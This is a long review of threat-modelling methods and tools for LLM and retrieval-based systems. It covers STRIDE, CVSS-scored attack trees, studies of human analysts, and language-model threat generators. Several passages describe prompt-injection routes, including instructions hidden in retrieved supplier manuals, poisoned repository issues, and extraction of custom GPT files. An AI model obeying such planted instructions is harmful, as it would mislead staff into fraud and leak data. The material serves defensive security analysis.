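The analysis also shows that the STRIDE questions asked about a part depend on how it is drawn. If the operator used an outside company's model through an API, the researchers would draw the model as an external entity, and the number of questions about it would fall from six to two, even though the operator would have less control over it. The medical knowledge base, the part most like a retrieval store, is already drawn as an external entity, so the table has no question about tampering with its documents. The researchers did, however, consider poisoned responses when they examined the model.

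The study assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy and excluded overreliance. This leaves out an important danger for a medical assistant, because a clinician could follow a wrong answer even when no one has attacked the system.

### Turning threats into ranked risks

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) arranges the threats in attack trees because a list of threats does not show which to deal with first. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. An OR node requires any one of the steps below it, while an AND node requires all of them.

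They identified four risks for the goal of interfering with medical procedures. They scored each risk's likelihood from 1 to 5, based on the easiest route to it, and multiplied that score by an impact score from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
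| One patient's details affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

This order is plausible but fragile. If the likelihood of misdiagnosis were rated 3 instead of 4, its score would fall to 15 and medication advice would come first. The researchers set the scores themselves and planned to ask healthcare and security experts to check them later.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then looked for a less subjective measure, which Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) describe in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* They added defences to the trees and scored each step with the exploitability formula from CVSS:

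*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors are how the attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to act. For each step, the researchers took the values from a published vulnerability that seemed similar.

An OR node takes the highest score below it because attackers can choose the easiest alternative. When an attack needs several steps, the path takes the lowest score among them because the hardest step limits the attack. In the prompt injection branch, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, which can be done in five ways, and then inject the instruction.

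| Way to control the prompt | *E* before | Defence | *E* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Second login factor and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Fewer permissions for each role | 1.23 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
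| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Stricter certificate checks | 1.62 |

With no defences in place, taking over a computer is the easiest way in. Its exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The injection stage has the same score, so the whole path also scores 3.89. A successful attack has a high impact on integrity, which adds 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The total is 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

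With all five defences in place, the easiest way in scores 1.62. The method also rates the injection as more complex when most of the ways in are complex, which lowers that stage's score to 2.22. The path's score is the lower of the two, 1.62, so the total falls to 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3.

| Defences | Control the prompt | Inject the instruction | Path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
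| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean up and separate prompt text only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

In the comparison, protecting only users' computers achieves less than cleaning up prompt text, because the attacker can switch to another way in. On the researchers' cost scale from 1 to 4, protecting the computers is rated 3, while the text measures are each rated between 1 and 3.

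Human approval has a cost of 4 and does not improve the final score once all five entry points are protected, because the method takes the lowest figure along the path. A clinician who checks the recommendation might still stop an injection that got past everything else, and Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend approval for high-impact actions.

The tree is less reliable for indirect injection. It places poisoned knowledge bases in the second stage, so an attacker must first control the prompt through one of the five ways in. But someone who can edit the knowledge base needs neither a user's session nor a user's computer. If editing it required only an ordinary account and scored 2.84, this route would avoid all five defences, and the final score would stay at 6.5 instead of falling to 5.3. For a retrieval system, the tree needs a separate branch that begins with write access to the documents.

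The scores are also of little use for ranking the attacks. Across the three attacker goals (interfering with procedures, leaking records and disrupting access), 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions that most attacks come over the network without special access and that each goal has one type of high impact. They recommend using the scores to compare defences. Even then, the scores measure how easily someone could exploit similar flaws in other products, not how likely this assistant is to have them.

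### Attacks on custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, analysed this platform and tried many of the attacks they identified.

The threat model covered three cases: a malicious developer, a malicious user, or both. It also included five channels through which data or commands pass: conversation, files, the network, program commands and logins to other services. Applying STRIDE to these roles and channels produced 26 attack vectors, of which 19 (73%) were partly or fully validated.

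The published total depends on the counting method. The summary table lists 15 kinds of attack, and counting each kind once for every combination of malicious parties gives 25, close to the published total. A team that counted only the kinds would report 15 for the same analysis.

The published examples show which attacks the researchers could illustrate with real or simulated cases, and which they only described.

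| STRIDE type | Illustrated with a case | Described as a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Hiding a malicious address behind a trusted domain name; steering a web search | |
| Tampering | Inserting an insult into a corrected email; returning malware in place of an edited document; changing a GPT's files or their permissions | |
| Repudiation | Finding that the sandbox's identifier changes between sessions, which makes actions harder to trace | Acting through a user's login to another service |
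| Information disclosure | Sending users to phishing sites; copying tax details to a file; reading system information | |
| Denial of service | | Directing many users' requests at one website; crashing the sandbox with runaway processes |
| Elevation of privilege | | Taking over an email account; escaping from the sandbox |

Tao and colleagues did not run some tests, to avoid affecting the real platform, so the 73% is not the success rate of 26 attempts. Some of the potentially most damaging attacks remain untested.

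The strength of the evidence also varies among the illustrated attacks. In one example, a malicious user alters a tax calculation program so that other users get wrong answers. But the changing identifiers suggest that each conversation has its own sandbox, in which case the altered program would affect other users only if the platform copied it back to the shared GPT.

The finding most relevant to retrieval is that when a GPT could run programs, users could list and download the files its developer had uploaded for it to consult. The researchers obtained files from public GPTs this way. As with the redundancy plan, people could read documents that had been supplied only to help a model answer. The staff assistant has no tool for running programs, so this particular attack would not work on it.

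However, Tao and colleagues consider only the developer and the user, so their scheme has no role for someone like the clerk, who merely writes a document that the system later reads. Their closest case is a malicious user who creates websites to appear in other people's searches.

*Opening A Pandora's Box*, a preprint by Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), gives the same totals and predates the opening of OpenAI's GPT store. The results therefore show what was possible on the platform around the end of 2023, and OpenAI may since have fixed some of the problems.

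A newer framework, *STRIDE-AI*, adapts STRIDE to generative AI and reports cutting the success rate of attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15%. This reduction was measured, unlike the calculated reductions for the healthcare assistant. It suggests that the safeguards worked against the attacks in the test, but another method or an experienced engineer might have produced the same safeguards.

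## Studies of people doing threat modelling by hand

Automated threat models are often evaluated against human-written ones, but people miss many threats. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) was the first study to measure how many threats analysts miss when they use STRIDE.

### Ten teams and a publishing system

Over two years, 41 master's students at KU Leuven in Belgium used STRIDE-per-element to analyse software for producing and selling digital newspapers. They worked in ten teams of three to five. Each team had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of 12 threat trees, which break the STRIDE types down into concrete threats. The teams started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish.

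Two of the researchers decided together which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked the reports independently. A team got credit for a threat if it gave one good example anywhere on its diagram.

| Measure | Average per team | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 8–53 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 | 2–52 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 1–15 |
| Precision | 81% | 53–94% |
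| Coverage | 36% | 13–96% |

Teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on the task, about half of them writing up the threats. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking for them, or 0.9 per hour when writing time is included.

The teams found 36% of applicable threats on average, but the median was only about 26%, because one team raised the average by finding 53 of 55. That team drew the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and also listed the most incorrect threats. Across all ten teams, those that drew larger diagrams or spent more hours did not tend to find more correct threats.

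The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the difficulty of finding threats as normal, and the teams that rated it harder tended to find more. Denial of service had the most overlooked threats, nearly three for every one found. The students may have been overwhelmed by the tree for that type, which had 20 entries. About half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong, often because the description was too vague to assess.

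In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and coverage was 31%. This supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weak because there were only four teams and one marker.

The third-year teams wrote more detailed requirements for login and access control after using STRIDE, a benefit the scores do not measure. Before using it, all of them assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they specified details such as session time limits and protection for passwords in transit.

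### How far to trust the 36%

The answer key came from the catalogue, so the 36% measures how thoroughly students applied a list they were given. A real threat that matched no entry in the trees would have counted as an error. The study therefore cannot show what share of the system's real threats the teams found.

The two markers disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats that the teams reported, but they had decided together beforehand which threats applied. Their agreement shows that two people can apply a shared list consistently, but two experts working separately might still write different lists.

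Experienced analysts might do better than students, although these students had more training than was usual at Microsoft. Shostack reported in 2008 that most practitioners there had no more than two hours of training. Van Landuyt and colleagues have since built separate baselines for experts and novices, according to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026).

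Gaps of this size distort any comparison with a single human threat model. Suppose 60 threats apply to a system and a person finds 20 of them. A program lists 30 threats, all correct. If the program is no more likely to find the person's threats than any others, about ten will match. Measured against the person's list, the program's precision is 10/30, or 33%, although all its threats are correct. Its coverage is 10/20, or 50%, which equals the true figure of 30/60. But if both tend to find the same obvious threats and 16 match, measured coverage rises to 80%, while true coverage is still 50%.

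Combining several people's lists would give a better reference. Scandariato and colleagues examined the information disclosure and denial of service threats that teams overlooked, and found none that teams repeatedly missed. If three typical teams each missed 74% of threats independently, together they would find about 60% (1 − 0.74³). Teams with the same training probably miss some of the same threats, so the real gain would be smaller.

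Coverage also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a serious one. When Tuma and colleagues tested an extended version of STRIDE in industry, participants using it found more high-priority threats, but those using ordinary STRIDE found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. A simple count of threats could favour either group. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), a user study on connected devices, also graded each attack scenario by how specific it was. This separates a finding such as an insecure Bluetooth version from an entry taken directly from STRIDE.

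### Judging threats that someone else found

Validation is the step in which a team decides which threats on its list are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats. They tested whether a data flow diagram (DFD) helps people who already have a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts of a system in time order. Participants rated DFDs as more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, but adding the DFD had no significant effect on their accuracy.

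Mbaka (2025), in the conference slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, claims that performance with and without the data flow diagram was statistically equivalent. This is a stronger claim than a non-significant result, which can mean only that a study was too small to detect a difference. Equivalence means that any difference probably fell within a margin the researchers considered unimportant, but the slides do not give that margin.

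This evidence cannot show whether DFDs help people find threats, because the participants were validating threats that had already been described to them. A DFD is most useful earlier, when it gives the analyst elements to ask about, as with the staff assistant's 79 questions. Someone can judge the threat "a supplier could hide an instruction in a manual" from the description alone, but an analyst without a diagram might never think of the supplier portal. A validation test would not detect that omission, because the threat would be missing from the list.

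DFDs did help with a different task. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 students questions about the code of two applications, such as which connections used encryption. Each student analysed one application with a DFD and the other without. They averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with the DFD and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement. But these DFDs included notes about features such as encryption and authorisation, with links to the relevant code, so some of the answers were on the diagram. The experiment shows that a well-labelled diagram helps people look up facts about a system. This is useful preparation for threat modelling, but it is easier than imagining an attack.

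### Adding advice from a language model

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment that tests DFDs and language-model advice together. They published the design as a registered report before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results.

They first ran a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged 20 threats, ten real and ten fabricated, in two scenarios. The scenarios were updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The last column below combines the two averages for each group.

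| Material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Fabricated threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| DFD only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |

Students with a language model accepted more of the real threats but also more of the fabricated ones. All 21 of them followed the first advice the model gave. Overall, students with no extra material did almost as well as those with only the language model, and those with both aids did little better than guessing.

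Mbaka and Tuma concluded that the DFD made no major difference. For real threats, however, the students without a DFD did better (*p* = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). With about ten students per group and several comparisons, this is only weak evidence that the DFD hindered students.

Their answer key is also debatable. One fabricated threat is that an attacker who has not logged in could submit code to the GitHub repository. They marked this false because owners can set branch protection rules that prevent it. Those rules are optional, so the right answer depends on whether the owners have turned them on, as well as on the design.

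The advice came from GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. A current model would probably give fewer wrong answers, but the students' readiness to accept the first answer may change more slowly, and most of them had little security knowledge to challenge it with.

Mbaka and Tuma intended to run the full experiment with practitioners. In slides from July 2025, Mbaka reported that some extra material was no better than none, and that adding more did not help. Participants considered some text, such as the threat description, more useful than the rest. The slides give no figures and do not identify the participants as practitioners or students. If the result holds, teams that want better validation should work on clear threat descriptions before they add more diagrams or AI advice.

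### What people know that the diagram leaves out

The experiments gave participants a prepared description of the system, which working teams often lack. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations in sectors such as finance and transport. These practitioners described methods they used at work, unlike the seven developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey, who rated methods they had only read about.

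Design documents were "almost never up-to-date", according to one practitioner, so sessions often began with people correcting the diagram. At the staff assistant's company, for example, an administrator might mention that staff sometimes edit the document store directly, which a diagram based on the original design would not show.

People also have to decide what to include in a threat model. Teams that start too early don't yet know the scope of the system, and those that start too late may face too much at once. Several organisations were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications that were already in use, and serious design flaws can be hard or impossible to fix at that stage.

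Another gap is business logic, which one practitioner said threat modelling tools make it difficult to include. Linking threats to business risks also took manual effort. For the staff assistant, someone from accounts would have to mention that staff pay into whatever account number the assistant gives them.

Judging which threats matter takes security expertise as well as knowledge of the business. One practitioner thought development teams would be guessing at risk levels even with a framework. Two said that incident responders are particularly helpful because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, but these staff rarely have time to attend.

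Most organisations used STRIDE loosely and did not work through its table, so the Leuven students followed a stricter procedure than many professionals do. Sessions usually ended when nobody had new ideas or when the team had covered every element. Running out of ideas is a poor sign that a list is complete, since the students missed most threats without realising it. One practitioner thought that developers who had seen the process once could do it themselves, except for a "last 5%" that security experts notice, but the students' results suggest that developers would miss more than that.

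Many of the practitioners valued the discussion itself because it taught developers to think about security. Participants in one case said threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. The Dutch government's cyber security centre sponsored the study and supplied the first contacts, and Verreydt and colleagues asked for people directly involved in threat modelling. Both choices probably skewed the sample towards organisations that think well of it. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts of their sessions and did not observe any.

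### From conventional software to language models

These studies covered conventional software, such as the publishing system, GitHub and Kubernetes. The Dutch interviews ended in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. The studies' figures for speed and coverage depend on the software, the catalogue and the analysts' training, so they should not be applied to retrieval systems.

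The causes of the missed threats are more likely to carry over to language-model and retrieval-augmented systems. Long lists overwhelmed students even when the attacks were well understood, and adding a RAG catalogue to STRIDE gives an analyst a longer list. Outdated documentation may also be a bigger problem, since changing a prompt or a document store can alter the system's behaviour even if its code stays the same.

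Validation also becomes harder with a language model. The Leuven students could work out which threats followed from a stated assumption that the system's connections were unencrypted. No design document can establish whether a model will obey an instruction in white text in a supplier's manual, and the answer may change when the company installs a new version of the model. The analyst can test the model, or follow Brauchler's method and assume that it will do whatever an attacker wants.

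## How automatic threat-report generators work

Two kinds of software generate threat reports. Rule-based tools compare each part of a diagram with a fixed library of threats. Language-model generators write the threats themselves from diagrams, documents or source code. A rule-based tool produces nothing when its library has no match, but a language model usually writes something plausible, so its errors are harder to notice.

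### Rules and a fixed library

In the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, each threat in the library has an "include" condition that generates it and an "exclude" condition that suppresses it. Microsoft's example is cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website passes malicious code to another user's browser. The tool generates this threat if the target is a web server or web application, unless the target sanitises (removes dangerous code from) both its input and its output.

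| Target on the diagram | Sanitises input | Sanitises output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | No | No | Cross-site scripting |
| Web application | Yes | No | Cross-site scripting |
| Web application | Yes | Yes | No threat |
| Language model, a new type the team has added | No | No | No threat |

A language model's answer can also carry malicious code into a browser, but the rule applies to only two types of element, and a language model is neither. The result depends, too, on what the analyst enters. If the analyst wrongly records that a web application sanitises everything, the report omits the threat.

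New element types therefore need new rules. When Microsoft added symbols for Azure cloud services, it added their threats and mitigations in the same release. A team that adds its own symbol for a language model has to write the rules too, and a rule that looks sensible can fail. Suppose the staff assistant's team writes a rule that generates a prompt injection threat when a flow crosses boundary C and its target is a language model. The rule would never apply, because retrieved passages cross boundary C on their way to the prompt builder (F8), and the flow that reaches the model (F9) stays inside the boundary.

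Threat Dragon, a free tool from OWASP, uses a table that lists the threat types for each kind of element. The table in OWASP's *Threat generation* includes repudiation for every data store, so it would produce 82 questions for the staff assistant instead of 79. Threat Dragon can also suggest threats based on properties, such as whether a flow is encrypted or uses a public network. OWASP bases many of these suggestions on a list of automated attacks on web applications, which is little help in identifying threats such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's manual.

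With rules, the same diagram always produces the same threats, and an analyst can trace each threat to the condition that triggered it. A larger library helps, but the generator still misses threats outside it. ThreatFinderAI, one of the methods Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared, extends its library with AI symbols. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* describes a test in which Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in a banking application's AI customer support.

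### Reading the diagram and documents

ThreMoLIA uses a language model to generate threat reports for applications that themselves contain language models. Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed it with four components: data aggregation, retrieval, prompting and quality assurance. The staff assistant example can illustrate which errors enter at each stage and whether a later stage could catch them.

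Data aggregation collects requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models of the same or similar projects. The generator's design also includes monitoring data from the running application, so that a new component would trigger a new threat model.

This step can miss a trust boundary. If the diagram omits boundary C, F8 looks like an ordinary internal flow, and the generator is less likely to report threats that depend on who wrote the passages F8 carries. A later step could catch the omission if a design document mentions that suppliers upload files. A program can check that a diagram has boundaries, but not that they are in the right places.

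Undocumented flows are harder to recover. Suppose no document mentions that the staff assistant's administrators can edit the document store directly. Every later step works from the same incomplete description, so none can find this flow. Monitoring data wouldn't reveal it either, because the store doesn't log direct edits.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues also expect company-specific terms and different styles of diagram to cause problems. If one document calls a store a "knowledge base" and another calls it a "document store", the generator may treat it as two stores. Someone who knows the system would spot the mistake quickly in a redrawn diagram, but could easily miss it in a long list of threats.

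### Retrieving catalogue entries and building the prompt

The version of ThreMoLIA described in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* stores threat frameworks for retrieval. It draws on STRIDE, LINDDUN, ATT&CK, ATLAS, and the OWASP lists for web applications, machine learning and language models.

The entries closest to the query may not be the most relevant. A description of F7 as "nearest chunks from the vector index" could bring back entries about database security and none about hidden instructions. The language model may still identify prompt injection from its training. A checker that compares the finished threats only with the retrieved entries would miss the gap, but a simple program could find it by listing the catalogue entries that the generator did not retrieve.

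The prompt then combines standing instructions, the user's request, the system description and the retrieved text. Too much text can cause the model to miss important details, or can exceed the model's limit so that some of it is cut off. Software can detect a cut by counting tokens, but detecting that the model overlooked a sentence in the middle of a long prompt is much harder.

Users also affect the result. In an early trial, Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT a vague request, and it replied with questions about whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and which framework to use. A newcomer might choose one component without realising that the clerk's attack passes through several. The researchers therefore want a prompt template that works reliably for people with different levels of security knowledge.

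### Writing the threats and removing duplicates

The model can invent a threat, miss one, or write one so general that it applies to almost any system. In one example from *PriMod4AI*, the model writes that biometric data may be exposed "if transferred without encryption". The generator's flow records have no field for encryption, so the threat is a guess about a fact that someone could look up.

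Software can reject a threat that doesn't mention any element of the diagram, but this is a weak test. The threat "An attacker could tamper with F1" mentions an element but is still wrong, because F1 is the staff assistant's upload connection, which detects changes. A checker needs access to the connection's settings to catch that error.

Language models give different answers on different runs, so combining runs can reveal more threats. One merged ThreMoLIA result covered more known vulnerabilities than either of the two results it combined. Merging also creates duplicates, and removing them can delete a distinct threat by mistake. For example, "a supplier's manual contains a hidden instruction to give a false account number" and "a supplier's manual gives a false account number" share most of their words, but the second involves no instruction and needs a different defence. Treating them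 as duplicates and keeping only the first would lose the second threat, and the software could restore it only if it had kept the original lists.

### Checking and rating

ThreMoLIA's quality assurance was designed to check the output's format first and then test metamorphic relations, which describe how the output should change when the input changes. For example, renaming the supplier portal should not remove any threats, and opening it to the public should not shorten the list. These tests can expose unstable results without a complete answer key. However, relations specific to threat modelling will require quality measures that the field still lacks. The results of these checks feed into a "health score" that users can try to improve by refining their request.

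The later version also uses a language model to automatically identify and remove hallucinated threats. This can shorten the report, but the study gives no error rate for this step, so it is unclear how many correct threats are deleted. A checker that only reviews the list also cannot detect threats missing from it.

A checker may also make the same errors as the generator. Suppose a report contains 20 false threats, and the checker catches 80% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all 20, four remain. If it makes the same error as the generator on ten of them, it misses those ten and two of the others, so 12 remain. The checker can miss omissions for the same reason. If both models treat a manual from an authenticated supplier as safe, the generator leaves out the clerk's attack and the checker doesn't flag the omission.

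Ratings depend on the results of all the earlier steps and on facts about the business. A generator that is given no information about how accounts staff use the answers will probably underrate the clerk's fraud. Someone from accounts could correct the rating, but only if the threat is still on the list.

### Starting from a user's description

STRIDE GPT originally worked from a user's description of an application, including its type, its login methods, and whether it faces the internet or handles sensitive data. It can now also read images, diagrams and source code. It checks the description for common designs such as RAG and adds the relevant threats, including vector store poisoning and data leaks between customers.

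Relying on a written description leaves the user to gather much of the information. If the user writes that the staff assistant "answers questions from company documents", the generator has no indication that suppliers wrote some of them. STRIDE GPT can reduce this risk by drawing a data-flow diagram from the description and letting the user correct it before generating threats from it. An employee who knows about the supplier portal might notice that it is missing from the diagram before the error spreads through the whole report.

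STRIDE GPT can also label threats with technique numbers from ATT&CK and ATLAS. It gives the model reference cards and tells it to use only the numbers on them. This should prevent invented numbers, but the model can still pick a real technique that doesn't fit the threat.

### PriMod4AI and its two knowledge bases

PriMod4AI looks for privacy threats and analyses one data flow at a time. One of its two knowledge bases contains LINDDUN's seven threat types. The other covers attacks missing from LINDDUN that target trained models, such as membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive data from a model's outputs. This second knowledge base draws on about 30 papers, standards and reports.

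For each flow, the software retrieves the seven closest passages from the two knowledge bases and puts them into a prompt with the flow's record. The language model returns each threat with a justification, a LINDDUN type, a stage in the AI system's life cycle and the knowledge base it came from. The prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat threats across flows without good reason. But the published algorithm handles each flow in a separate prompt, so the model has no access to the threats it generated for other flows.

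The evaluation used a face authentication system and a self-driving system, with two language models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. No expert answer key existed, so the researchers compared the results with those of PILLAR, an older generator that applies LINDDUN using a language model, but without retrieval or a separate list of attacks on models. PILLAR wrote threats of all seven types for every flow, and a human analyst removed the irrelevant ones.

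The middle column of the table below gives the share of the seven threat types that PriMod4AI reported per flow, on average. Recall is the share of PILLAR's filtered results that PriMod4AI also found, where each result is a pair of a flow and a threat type.

| System and version | Types reported per flow | Recall against PILLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Face authentication, broader version | 82.1% | 85.0% |
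| Face authentication, narrower version | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| Self-driving, GPT-OSS | 81.1% | 85.2% |
| Self-driving, Llama 3.1 | 71.3% | 80.2% |

For face authentication, the paper's summary credits the broader version to GPT-OSS, while its flow-by-flow results credit it to Llama 3.1.

Most of the 77.5–85.2% recall could result from PriMod4AI reporting so many types. A program that chose types at random for 82.1% of the possible pairs would match about 82.1% of PILLAR's results. By this measure, PriMod4AI did only about 3 to 9 percentage points better than chance. Matching a type also doesn't mean the two tools found the same threat.

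The researchers then measured how often the two language models agreed on whether a threat was present, including the attacks on trained models. Raw agreement was 78% for face authentication and 71.5% for self-driving. They reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.75 and 0.69. Those values are impossible for yes-or-no judgements, because the raw agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.58 and 0.47.

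Even the raw agreement is probably too high, because the software treated two threat names as the same if they shared more than a fifth of their combined words. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" are different attacks, but they would count as a match because they share two of their four distinct words.

GPT-OSS reported nine groups of model attacks for face authentication and 11 for self-driving, while Llama 3.1 reported five and seven. The second knowledge base therefore adds threats outside PILLAR's scope, but nobody can say how many are real without expert judgements.

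### Generating threat models from source code

Source code can reveal data flows that documents omit. The staff assistant's code would show that the prompt builder reads the chat log and that ingestion discards the list of permitted readers, but not that suppliers share passwords or that accounts staff trust the answers.

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, begins by generating a threat model from a project's code repository. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, an AI model summarises the architecture and entry points, classifies the type of repository and runs specialised extractors, and the software merges the results. The threat model then guides vulnerability scans, which continue as developers add code. OpenAI advises users to edit the threat model first if the findings miss areas they care about.

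A mistake in the threat model can therefore affect what the scanner finds. Codex Security tries to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated container, which helps remove false alarms. But this step cannot catch a flaw that the scan missed because the threat model left out the supplier portal.

Scanning new code doesn't guarantee that a threat model is up to date. OpenAI tells users to revise their threat model to match the architecture, trust boundaries and business context. The energy company Equinor recommends storing the threat model beside the code and using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to review and update it with each change. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes an in-house agent that creates or improves a threat model, then submits a draft to the security team.

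According to the STRIDE GPT changelog, an earlier version of the tool's source-code analysis left two of the six services in crAPI, an OWASP application, out of its plan and still recorded the analysis as complete. The planner had sampled files in alphabetical order, so folders early in the alphabet could use up the whole sample. Version 0.20 samples every folder and records which parts it skipped or failed to analyse. It also checks that any code quoted as evidence appears in the file. This check catches invented quotations but not wrong conclusions drawn from real code.

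These documents explain how the tools work but not how well they perform. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) report measurements for another generator that works from source code, although they built it themselves at Amazon. ThreatForest reads a repository, describes possible threats, expands them into attack trees, matches each step to an ATT&CK technique and suggests mitigations. Fixed checks catch missing fields and broken references, and people can review the results at three points.

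The generator was tested on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three language-model raters scored the results from 0 to 1, and a fourth could confirm or lower the scores. The tests also included a simpler version, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced everything in a single conversation and chose the techniques itself.

| Measure | ThreatForest | Single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
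| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ATT&CK matches | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Average cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The longer process produced more attack steps but mostly lower-quality entries. ThreatForest chose each technique by vector similarity, and the raters considered only 29% of the matches defensible. Its minimum similarity score was so low that it rejected almost nothing. The single conversation scored 63% and invented no technique numbers, so the main problem was choosing the wrong real technique. However, the two versions wrote different attack steps, and some of the gap may exist because the simpler version's steps were easier to classify.

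A bad match can affect the rest of the report. ThreatForest writes a mitigation for each matched technique, and its fixed check only confirms that the mitigation exists. ThreatForest also uses the similarity score to help estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each step, and it displays the most likely paths first, so a bad match can change the order in which people read the threats.

These scores don't measure coverage, because Leo and colleagues had no list of the threats in each application. ThreatForest generated exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which suggests that the number depends more on the generator than on the application.

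The raters may also miss the same things as the generator. A model from a different family agreed with them on 12 of 14 technique matches, which is reassuring, but the sample is tiny. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that both families could make the same mistakes. Human experts were to review the ratings, but the published scores come from the language models.

### Poisoned inputs

A generator that retrieves documents is a RAG system, so an attacker can try to poison its inputs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) classifies repository data as untrusted text that can carry a prompt injection. The attackers it considers include a contributor who can open issues (bug reports or requests) but cannot change the code.

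If a generator reads issues, a contributor could falsely write in one that the company has closed the supplier portal. The language model might then leave the portal out of the threat model. This attack is hard to notice because the output is missing a threat but contains no suspicious text. If a Codex Security user pasted the false statement into the threat model, it would also influence later scans.

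Generators that can open files may also leak secrets. Before version 0.20, STRIDE GPT's file tools could read version-control folders, where some automated systems store access tokens. Version 0.20 blocks those folders.

ThreMoLIA also risks repeating omissions from the earlier threat models it uses. If last year's report missed the supplier portal, the generator may retrieve that report as evidence and leave the portal out again. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that language models can favour text written by other language models, so a generated report could influence the output more than a developer's correction. One precaution is to run the generator again without earlier reports or text from outsiders, and have someone investigate any threat that appears only in that run.

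## Generated reports scored against human threat models

One way to score a generator is to run it on a system that people have already analysed and compare its list of threats with theirs, although people miss threats too.

Most systems in these tests contain no language model and retrieve no documents. They include biometric login, 5G networks, banking software and ordinary web applications. The results give some evidence of how generators handle conventional software, but they can't establish whether a generator would find a threat such as a line hidden in a manual that the system retrieves.

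### Six tools and two biometric systems

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) tested six generators built on language models. The generators wrote 56 threat models for two systems that use biometric authentication. For comparison, the researchers built four baselines to represent novice and expert human threat modellers.

*Mollaeefar, Majid*, a publications page from the Italian research institute FBK, lists nine authors for the study, with Van Landuyt first. Four of the nine also created PILLAR, the privacy threat generator that *PriMod4AI* used as its standard of comparison, so they have no obvious reason to make such tools look bad.

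The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools' relative performance was low, especially at finding expert-level threats. The study's abstract doesn't include scores for these results.

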